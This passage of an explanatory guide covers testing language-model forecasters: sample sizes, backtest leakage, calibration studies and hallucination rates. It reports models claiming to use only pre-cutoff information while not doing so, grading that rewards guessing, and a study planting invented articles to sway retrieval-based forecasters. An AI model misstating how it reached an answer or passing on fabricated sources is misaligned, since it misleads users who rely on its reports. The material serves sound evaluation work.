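1. **Write the questions and their resolution rules.** "Will fuel be expensive this winter?" has no definite answer. "Will the average diesel price that the energy ministry publishes for January be at least 10% above its October figure?" has one. The rule should also cover awkward cases, such as a figure that the ministry later revises.
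2. **Fix the system.** She writes down the model version, the prompt, the search and reasoning settings, and the number of answers she averages. If she changes the prompt halfway, she has two small trials instead of one.
3. **Record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome.** Next to each one she notes the date, the base rate and any market price on that day. She may not drop a question later because it turned out to be unfair.
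4. **Wait, and settle each question by its rule.**
5. **Score the system, the base rate and the market on the same questions.**

If she tested the system on one question each winter, she would need decades to collect enough outcomes. She therefore needs more questions with shorter horizons, for instance on diesel, petrol and heating oil in several regions, four and eight weeks ahead. These resemble her real decision less closely, and a system may do better at four weeks than at four months, but she has to accept some of this mismatch to get enough outcomes in a reasonable time.

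The comparisons in the last step matter as much as the score. Suppose the price rose by at least 10% in 6 of the past 20 winters, a base rate of 30%. If that frequency continues, answering 30% every time will score 0.21. A system that scores 0.22 is then worse than the base rate, although it beats the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If the probabilities implied by a market price score 0.18, a system that scores 0.20 has some skill, but the market is the better source of forecasts.

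She can also score the decisions the forecasts would have led to. Suppose prices rose on 30 of 100 trial questions. The system gave more than 30% on 40 questions, and prices rose on 20 of those. It gave less than 30% on the other 60, and prices rose on 10. If she had paid 30,000 to fix the price whenever the forecast exceeded 30%, and each of the 10 other rises had cost her 100,000, she would have spent 40 × 30,000 + 10 × 100,000 = 2.2 million. Always paying and never paying would each have cost 3 million.

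Denning doubts that anyone can validate a language model this way, but resolution rules make it possible. His objection still applies to any output without such a rule, including the system's written explanation, its list of risks, and its answer to "what will happen to our industry?". Users often ask for these, and a good score on percentage forecasts is little evidence that they are reliable.

### How many forecasts are enough

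Suppose the system gave each of 40 events in the trial an 80% probability, and 26 of them (65%) happened. If the true frequency were 80%, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed and the true frequency) would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 percentage points. The 15-point gap is therefore about 2.4 standard errors. If the system were perfectly calibrated, 26 or fewer of the events would happen only about 2% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence of overconfidence.

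The gap is weaker evidence if the manager found it by looking through ten groups of forecasts for the worst one. The chance that at least one of ten calibrated groups looks this overconfident is about 18%. The calculation also assumes that the 40 events are independent, and fuel prices in neighbouring regions are not independent. If the events fell into eight clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster, the standard error would be √3 times as large, about 11 points, and the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors.

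Paleka and colleagues give an extreme case of questions whose answers depend on the same event. In 2023, a forecaster could have guessed the winner of the 2024 US presidential election and answered every question about American politics in 2025 on that assumption. Half the time, this forecaster would beat any honest forecaster across dozens of questions, and would appear skilled because of one lucky guess.

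Comparing two systems takes many more questions than checking one for gross overconfidence. Suppose the true difference between their average Brier scores is 0.01, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.10. With n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.10 / √n. A difference of 0.01 reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors when n is (1.96 × 0.10 / 0.01)², or about 384. With 50 questions, the standard error is 0.014, which is larger than the true difference, so the worse system will often get the better score.

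The spread is 0.10 when the two forecasts typically differ by about 10 percentage points. For example, if one system gives 60% and the other 50%, the first scores better by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it does not. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 points, the spread is about 0.20 and the number of questions needed rises to about 1,540.

Even 384 questions are too few to detect a real difference of 0.01 reliably, because it would reach significance only about half the time. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, count an effect as detectable only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, which gives it about an 80% chance of reaching significance. By that rule, the trial needs 784 questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models on the same questions and found that a difference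 of 0.009 on about 1,500 questions was significant, but one of 0.004 was not.

The fuel manager needs fewer forecasts because she doesn't have to rank systems. She only needs to know whether prices rise more than 30% of the time when the system gives a probability near 45%. If they really rise 45% of the time, 45 such forecasts give a standard error of 7.4 points, which puts her 30% threshold two standard errors below the true rate. If they rise only 25% of the time, she would need nearly 300 forecasts to show that the rate is below 30%. But that mistake costs her only 5,000 on average, so she can accept not detecting it.

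### Backtests and leakage

A live trial takes months, so developers usually rely on backtests, in which they ask a system to forecast as of some past date and score it immediately. A backtest is fair only if the system gets no information from after that date, and the outcome can leak in several ways.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a system in 2025 a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the question has already been resolved can deduce that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early and so needed no forecasting, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. The remedy is to include only questions that could have resolved either way by the day of the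 test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers reached accuracies above 80% on the set's yes-or-no questions by picking up such clues. Companies that close down also disappear from the news, and then from the questions. A firm that tests bankruptcy forecasts on its current suppliers makes the same mistake, because it leaves out the suppliers that failed.

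The outcome of a past event may be in a model's training data. Providers publish a cutoff date for that data, but only as a guide. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that no meeting was on record. When they told it in the instructions that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, which was in November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A chatbot's standing instructions can also contain recent facts, such as who is president. It is safest to test only on events that happen after both the model's release and the last change to those instructions.

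A slight leak of information about an outcome is enough to spoil a backtest. If the leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times what it would have been, and the Brier score, which is the squared error, shrinks to (1 − w)² times. Suppose that without the leak, a system would have given 40% to a price rise that happened, for a score of 0.36. If its training data includes signs that fuel was expensive that winter, and these move the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score drops by three quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie, who derive this rule, point out that the gain is largest on events that surprised people. A leaky backtest will therefore make a system look best at predicting shocks, which is what many buyers most want from it.

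Researchers tested a rule for predicting how much leaked outcomes improve a model's forecasting score. They gave two copies of one model the same further training, except that only the first copy's documents included the outcomes of the forecast questions. The first copy's Brier score was better than the second's by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64. The rule predicted the pattern well except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated the gain.

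Zhang and Stadie show that researchers can't detect leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, though many use this check. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that auditors take for a leak. A model knows more about the months close to its cutoff, and this legitimate knowledge fades with time. Auditors can't distinguish its effect from that of memorised outcomes by scores alone, however many questions they use.

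A sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff suggests a leak, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop at that date. An auditor can also compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. Using archived live forecasts from other models in the same family, Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, more than four times the lead that superforecasters still had on ForecastBench in January 2026. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and they describe it as a trace of contamination at that date, not as a correction to the model's whole record. They found no significant leak on forecasting questions in the other models at the dates they tested, though the tests could have missed leaks of up to 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. With the same kind of test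 on dated programming problems, where earlier work had documented contamination, they found significant jumps for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at their cutoffs.

A system with search can look up the answers to past questions. Developers try to prevent this with search engines' date filters. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues audited two of these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). With Google's filter set to exclude later pages, searches still returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of 393 questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. Site owners update old pages without changing the date, and an old article may carry a sidebar of new headlines. Sometimes what a page omits also reveals later information.

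Documents that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer greatly improved the model's score. With clean documents from the Google audit, it scored 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to every question. With the leaking documents, it scored 0.10. A buyer who saw only the second score would think the system forecasts as well as an expert.

Removing pages that reveal the outcome does not fully solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to the period before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute came up prominently. The pages may have been old, but today's search rankings reflect which pages later became important. Filtering can also bias the evidence. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher updated it, and deleting it removes misleading evidence that a forecaster would have seen at the time.

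The sounder method is to backtest with a copy of the web saved at the time of the forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, stores 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses for each question at that time, but still warns that careful backtesting does not guarantee accuracy in the real world. A buyer should therefore ask whether a seller's record comes from live forecasts or a backtest and, if it is a backtest, how the seller kept later information out.

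### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Some researchers try to avoid leakage by telling the model that today is a date in the past and that it must not use information from after that date. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models can follow this instruction when forecasting American interest rates, inflation and growth.

One test compares a model's forecasts from two prompts. The first supplies the latest economic figures, gives the current date as 15 May 2005, and instructs the model not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The second keeps the figures and the instruction but gives a current date well after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would produce the same range of forecasts for both, because it could use nothing it knew about 2005. If the ranges differ, the model is using knowledge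 it was told to ignore.

The other test moves the limit forward to the first forecast date, so the model may use information from its training about the world in 2005. This is meant to catch a subtler bias, which can make a model forecast the past better than the future even if it has no information about the outcomes. Its training data includes the speeches, policy papers and commentary of 2005, but for a date after its release it has only the figures in the prompt.

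None of the models passed either test. Passing would not have proved that a backtest was free of later information. The failures clearly show that the instruction did not keep the models from using such information, though not how far off the scores are. The wording of an answer doesn't reveal the problem. One sample response opens with an assurance that it uses only information available up to 15 May 2002.

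Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, by a different Li and co-authors, showing that prompting a model to forget does not reproduce real ignorance. Zhang and Stadie cite Lopez-Lira and co-authors (2025) for the same conclusion. The manager therefore can't test a chatbot on last winter's prices by asking it to pretend it doesn't know them.

### Replaying the past from a sealed archive

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest that prevents models from finding the outcomes through search. The system can search only a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and the database returns nothing written after the forecast date. The archive cannot remove what a model learned in training, so the researchers used nine models that were all older than the test period. Anyone who repeats the test with newer models will need newer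 questions.

With the leak closed, search still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit was concentrated in questions about sports, awards and commodity prices, which Reddit users discuss in concrete detail beforehand.

Search made the models less accurate when the archive they searched contained mostly enthusiasm. Many of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. Without search, the models stayed near that base rate and were usually right. With search, they found fans predicting success and treated their excitement as evidence. Across eight models, search made 31 more entertainment answers wrong than it corrected. The same error could occur on a fuel question if the web is full of alarmed commentary about a refinery.

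The scores do not carry over to ordinary use. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which an automated check had found strong evidence in the archive, which favours search. They also balanced the outcomes, so about half of the 216 markets resolved to yes. In the original pool, 83% resolved to no, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored about 0.14 there, better than the 0.179 that is a good score on the balanced set.

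### What calibration tests have found

Companies that sell language models rarely publish calibration figures, so users have to rely on outside tests or run their own. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of other test results but nothing on calibration.

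The best-known outside test on future events is KalshiBench. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Nel measured expected calibration error, which sorts the forecasts into bands such as 70–80%, takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of forecasts. The five models scored from 0.120 to 0.395, where zero is perfect. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than it would have had by forecasting the base rate every time.

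A scoring error probably explains part of these poor results. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give the probability that the answer was "yes". Nel's counts suggest that most of the models often gave their confidence in their own answer instead, even when it was "no".

| Model | Calibration error | Times it answered "yes" | Times it gave 50% or more | Average confidence | Answers right |
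|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 numbers was below 50%. If it was 90% sure of "no" and wrote 90, the scoring treated this as a 90% chance of "yes". If the event did not happen, the forecast scored 0.81 instead of 0.01. Only one model gave about as many numbers below 50% as "no" answers, and it was also the only one that beat the base rate.

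The last two columns don't depend on this confusion, because average confidence measures only how far the numbers lie from 50%. All five models were overconfident, from 4.5 points for Claude to 16 points for Qwen. That is a real fault, but a much milder one than one would infer from an error of 0.395. Anyone running their own trial should check that each number in their spreadsheet is the probability that the event will happen, not the model's confidence in its answer.

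Claude's lead over the base rate is also uncertain. Claude scored 0.227 and the base rate scored 0.240, but the distribution of Claude's forecasts implies a spread of about 0.25 per question, so the lead is less than one standard error. The larger test by Li and colleagues gives clearer evidence about models without search. On questions from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 and beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033, a small but significant margin. Leakage may account for part of that margin, because the test period starts before some of those models' cutoffs.

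A low calibration error doesn't prove skill, as Anna showed by always forecasting 50%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the error depends on how the tester draws the bands. A tester should report it alongside a Brier score, not in place of one.

Overconfidence also varies with the difficulty of the question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions, mostly about facts, logic and reading. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. On the easier sets, though, most were underconfident.

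LifeEval tests how closely a model's stated probabilities match the real ones. A typical question gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess the age of death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability for any guess, so researchers could score the model's answers without waiting for an outcome. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2% when the real figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The models were more confident about the wider range, but their confidence rose much less than the real probability did. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

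If users test a system on convenient questions that are easier than the real decision, its forecasts may seem cautious in the trial but be overconfident when users rely on them.

On LifeEval, models with extended reasoning had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Nel concluded that more reasoning makes calibration worse, but he relied mainly on the doubtful figure for GPT-5.2. The LifeEval result is more convincing, and Metaculus also found that extra reasoning improved its own bots.

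### Why contest systems do better

Differences in what each test measured explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and those from ForecastBench, where some systems match superforecasters, and FutureEval, where some come close to professionals. KalshiBench used models from 2025, gave them only the question and its rules, and took a single answer from each. Michael and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and most of their questions were not about the future. The leading contest systems of 2026 use newer models, search the web and combine many estimates. On ForecastBench's market questions, they also receive the market price.

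Any one of these differences can matter more than the choice of model. The Bridgewater system did worse than answering 50% to every question until it was given search, and that change alone made its score very good. Brier scores also depend heavily on the questions, which differ between tests. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about which is the better forecaster by comparing Claude Opus 4.5's 0.227 on Kalshi questions with the Bridgewater system's 0.1076 on ForecastBench.

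A language model can give mediocre forecasts when someone asks it once, without search, and still be the main component of an expert-level system. The manager should look at evidence from tests that query the model the way she does. If she types her question into a chatbot with search turned off and takes the first number, KalshiBench is a better guide than FutureEval.

### Correcting the numbers

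If a trial shows that a system is overconfident, she can adjust its forecasts. Nel recommends this before anyone bases a decision on a model's percentages, though he did not test it. One common method, Platt scaling, uses past results to choose two numbers, a and b:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

The Bridgewater formula is the special case where a = 0 and b = √3. Values of b above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them towards it.

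The result depends on having data across the whole range of probabilities. In the trial where 65% of the events given an 80% chance happened, setting a to 0 and b to 0.45 correctly turns 80% into 65%, but so does setting a to −0.77 and b to 1. The first correction fits a system that exaggerates in both directions and the second fits one that leans towards "yes", so they give very different answers for other probabilities.

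| Original forecast | If the system exaggerates | If it leans towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 45% | 48% | 28% |
| 20% | 35% | 10% |

On the fuel question, the manager should fix the price under one correction but not under the other, and the 40 events don't show which correction is right. She also needs outcomes for forecasts near 20% and 45%. If events given 20% happen about a third of the time, the system's forecasts are too extreme. If they happen a tenth of the time, it overestimates the chance of "yes".

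With 40 events, the 95% confidence interval around the 65% runs from about 50% to 80%, so the true correction could be twice as large or hardly needed. She should fit the correction on the earlier forecasts and check it on the later ones, because a formula usually fits the data that produced it better than new data. She also shouldn't use another system's correction. Bridgewater's, for example, would raise an overconfident 80% to 92%.

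Recalibration changes a system's probabilities but keeps events in the same order, so if the system gives every event 50%, recalibration can't show which are more likely. Because overconfidence grows with difficulty, a correction fitted on easy questions will be too weak for hard ones.

Averaging several answers cancels errors that vary from one answer to the next. It also moderates extreme answers, which helps when single answers are overconfident. If one run gives 90% and another 50%, the average is 70%. This moderating effect may be one reason why the Bridgewater system, which averages ten runs, needs a formula that moves its forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

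Averaging more forecasts soon stops helping when their errors are correlated. If k forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them leaves a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of the original error variance. With ρ at 0.6, ten forecasts leave 64% and a thousand leave 60%. Li and colleagues found that different models tend to miss on the same questions. The correlation between their squared errors averaged 0.62 on the later questions, and the errors were most similar among the Claude models. Averaging forecasts from five versions of one company's model therefore reduces error much less than averaging five independent forecasts would.

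Evidence for combining large groups of different models is also limited. Li and colleagues cite Schoenegger and co-authors (2024), who found that the combined forecast of twelve models rivalled a human crowd's on 31 questions. Even if the difference in scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10 across questions, a test that small could not reliably detect an average difference below about 0.035.

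### When a test result goes out of date

A trial tests one system, and providers keep replacing the models inside these systems. Eliseev and Seleznev remark that the top ten of a popular model ranking rarely includes anything more than two months old. At ten questions a week, the manager would need nine months to collect 384 forecasts, and the provider could replace the model before the trial ended.

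A newer model may forecast worse than the one it replaces. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 by 0.009, a significant difference. On geopolitical questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 (lower is better), though there were only 34 such questions.

Rerunning the old trial on a new model would be a backtest. It can't establish how well the new model forecasts, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. A user can choose a service that lets her keep a fixed version and, when a new one arrives, run both on the same fresh questions for a while before switching. This is slow, but each question tests both versions.

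Conditions also change, so Denning's warning that a validated model may not stay valid applies here. Search can supply the news that a war has closed a shipping route, but not a measure of how accurate the system's forecasts are during a war. If a war closes a route this winter, the manager may have several hundred scored forecasts from calm months and none from a crisis, and therefore no measure of the system's error on the forecast she needs most.

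## Checking the facts behind a forecast

The manager can't tell from a good record over hundreds of forecasts whether this one rests on something untrue. The system that put the chance of a price rise at 45% gave a refinery outage as its main reason, so she has to find out whether the outage happened. Language models sometimes invent such events, though how often depends heavily on the task. In her case, one invented event is enough to reverse the decision.

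### Why language models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as an ordinary statistical error. The researchers asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing, which is telling valid statements from erroneous ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. A language model can sort the pile because it assigns a probability to any text. Statements with a probability above 1/|E| count as valid and the rest as errors, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training on a large body of text, Kalai and colleagues prove that

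error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the training text lies above the threshold and how often the model's own text does. Ordinary training keeps δ small.

Twice the sorting error equals the share of errors that land above the threshold plus the share of training text that falls below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as their share of all errors. If 10% of the training text falls below the threshold, about 10% of what a calibrated model writes does too. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Everything else the model writes below the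 threshold is an error.

Suppose a calibrated model misclassifies 20% of claims about birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones, is about 0.005. At least 39% of the model's answers about birthdays will then be wrong.

Telling true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can learn it only from the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much was missing from it. If many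 birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often. An outage at a minor refinery is more like the birthday of someone mentioned in a single obituary, and if it happened after the training cutoff, the model can find it only through search.

The proof does not depend on a language model's feedback loop, which Denning partly blames for hallucination, so a model that wrote whole answers at once would make these errors too. The loop may still make hallucination worse. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and that the ratio rose with model size. These figures are tentative because they come from one researcher's preprint on small open models, but they give the manager a reason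 to closely check the statements next to any false one she finds in an answer.

### Grading that rewards guessing

After the first stage, developers train a model further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

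They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. With confidence p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3).

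| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the others. A user can put one of these rules in her prompt, but Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would follow it.

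None of this proves Denning's claim that hallucinations are inherent in the design of language models, because the lower bound covers only calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else, though it would imitate its training text poorly. A model that can look things up can also find facts it never learned, but when the search finds nothing definite, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

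Abstaining also withholds correct answers, though, because a model can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The simulated model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as methods in published studies do. If it did so as well as the best of those methods, it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues conclude that providers are often unwilling to accept this loss. They suggest that models should give doubtful answers but mark them as doubtful, which current models do poorly.

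### How often models state falsehoods

Denning gives hallucination rates of under 5% in general use and above 70% in narrow fields. Published tests have produced figures near both, but those results depend as much on the task and the method of counting as on the field.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions for *HalluHard* about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They followed each with further questions and, except in programming, required the models to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. They also cite results from two easier tests, SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics.

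*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often models name software packages that don't exist. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models analyse databases and counted the findings that could not have come from the data. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of 6,000 questions on specialist knowledge.

| Task | Model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
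| Long answers on well-documented topics, no search | GPT-5 family | About 1% |
| Findings from supplied databases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 4% of findings |
| Names of software packages | Five models | 3.6% to 5.0% of packages |
| Short factual questions, with search | GPT-5 with reasoning | About 5% of answers |
| Recall of specialist facts | Claude Fable 5.1 | About 24% of answers |
| Specialist claims with sources, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 30% of claims |
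| Specialist claims with sources, no search | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 60% of claims |

Programming is a narrow field, yet models invent packages at a rate close to Denning's figure for general use. The best model in the 2026 test invented 3.63% of the packages it named, almost the same as the 3.59% for the best model in a similar 2024 test.

Part of the spread comes from how hallucinations are counted. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the specialist questions correctly and scored 43, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 24% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 24 / 33, or about 73%, even though it was right two times out of three. Artificial Analysis's published figures imply a rate of about 86% for the earlier GPT-5.5.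 Denning gives no source for his 70%, so a reader can't tell what it measures.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on this measure, at 1%. It almost never gives a wrong answer when it could decline, so a model can abstain in practice. However, the rate does not measure how many questions the model can answer.

The *HalluHard* figures are high partly because Fan and colleagues looked for difficult material. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A true statement with the wrong source also counts as an error. Another language model judged the answers. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

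Search halved the rate, but models still cited real sources for details those sources don't contain. In one example, a model correctly named the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its designers required answers that don't change over time. The manager could face the same fault if the system links to a real article about the refinery that reports only planned maintenance.

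None of these tests measured the reasons attached to forecasts. A claim about one refinery that comes with a link is closest to the *HalluHard* tasks with search, so the manager shouldn't assume a hallucination rate under 5%. The low rate for supplied data suggests that the system will invent fewer facts if she pastes in the ministry's figures and the refinery operator's notices herself.

### What one false fact does to a forecast

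Converting a probability to odds makes it easy to remove one piece of evidence from a forecast. A probability of 45% corresponds to odds of 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. Suppose the reported outage tripled the odds of a price rise, but the manager searches the operator's notices and the trade press and finds no outage. She divides the odds by three to get 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27 / 1.27, or about 21%. That is below her 30% threshold, so she should no longer pay to fix the price.

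The result is also a little below the 25% that her statistical model estimated from past prices, so the system's other evidence must have pointed slightly against a rise.

She can use the same arithmetic to work out which facts she needs to check. Her threshold of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43, so her forecast drops below it if the odds fall by a factor of more than 1.9. If a claim that raised the odds by half turned out to be false, the forecast would fall only to 35% and she would still fix the price. If two such claims were false, it would fall to 27%. She can therefore miss a problem if she checks only the claim that raised the odds most, especially if false claims cluster as Chakrabarti found.

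A failed search doesn't prove that there was no outage. If w is the chance that the outage was real, her forecast is roughly w × 45% + (1 − w) × 21%, which exceeds 30% once w is above about 38%. If the operator has to publish every outage and its notices show none, w is much lower than that, but it may not be if the refinery is in a country with little public reporting.

Forecasts seldom show how much weight the system gave to a fact. The manager can estimate the outage's weight by comparing the odds from forecasts made with and without it in the evidence. She needs several runs of each version. For the runs without the outage, turning off search and pasting in the remaining evidence is safer than telling the model to disregard the outage, because the models in the Bank of Russia tests kept using information they had been told not to use.

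### When more news makes a forecast worse

The system may have found the outage in an inaccurate article rather than inventing it. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how far false articles move a forecast. They took 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and built three forecasters from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each forecaster searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, using only those a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. It rated the results for relevance, summarised the best ones and took the median of five forecasts. Lu and Zhang then added articles they had invented to support a chosen outcome.

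A forecast can change by chance or because adding any article on the topic shifts it, so the researchers measured both effects. When they ran the simplest forecaster twice on the same material, its probabilities differed by an average of 6 percentage points. As a placebo, they added five balanced articles on each question's topic, which raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Five invented articles in favour of "yes" raised the forecast probability by 13 to 22 percentage points more than the placebo did. With the simplest forecaster, they moved 74% of the forecasts that started below 50% to above 50%, compared with 30% for the placebo. A single invented article moved 56% of them above 50%. On the question of whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025, five articles raised one forecast from 15% to 95%, while the market probability was 9%.

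The same articles had nearly the same effect whether Lu and Zhang labelled them as coming from major news agencies or from obscure websites. A stricter relevance filter made the problem worse, because the invented articles looked more relevant than the real ones and so made up a larger share of what remained. Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median reduced the effect, but this fails once most of the articles are invented.

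Genuine news could also make forecasts worse. With no added articles, the simplest forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with it. Its average forecast rose with the number of articles it kept, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. Some of its worst errors followed real reports that pointed to the wrong outcome. The forecasters apparently treated anything on the topic as strong evidence, much as the models in the Reddit test took fans' excitement as evidence of a hit.

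A better score does not show that the evidence was true, since false articles sometimes improved the score. False articles supporting "no" improved the plainest forecaster's score from 0.250 to 0.217, because its forecasts had been too heavily skewed towards "yes".

These findings come from small models that forecast badly. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than all three forecasters. The leading systems use much larger models and may weigh sources better, but Lu and Zhang did not test them. Until someone tests them, the manager shouldn't count five articles about the outage as five confirmations just because the system did.

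### Stated reasons and internal signals

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) tested whether the reasons given with a forecast describe how the system reached its number. The test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting.

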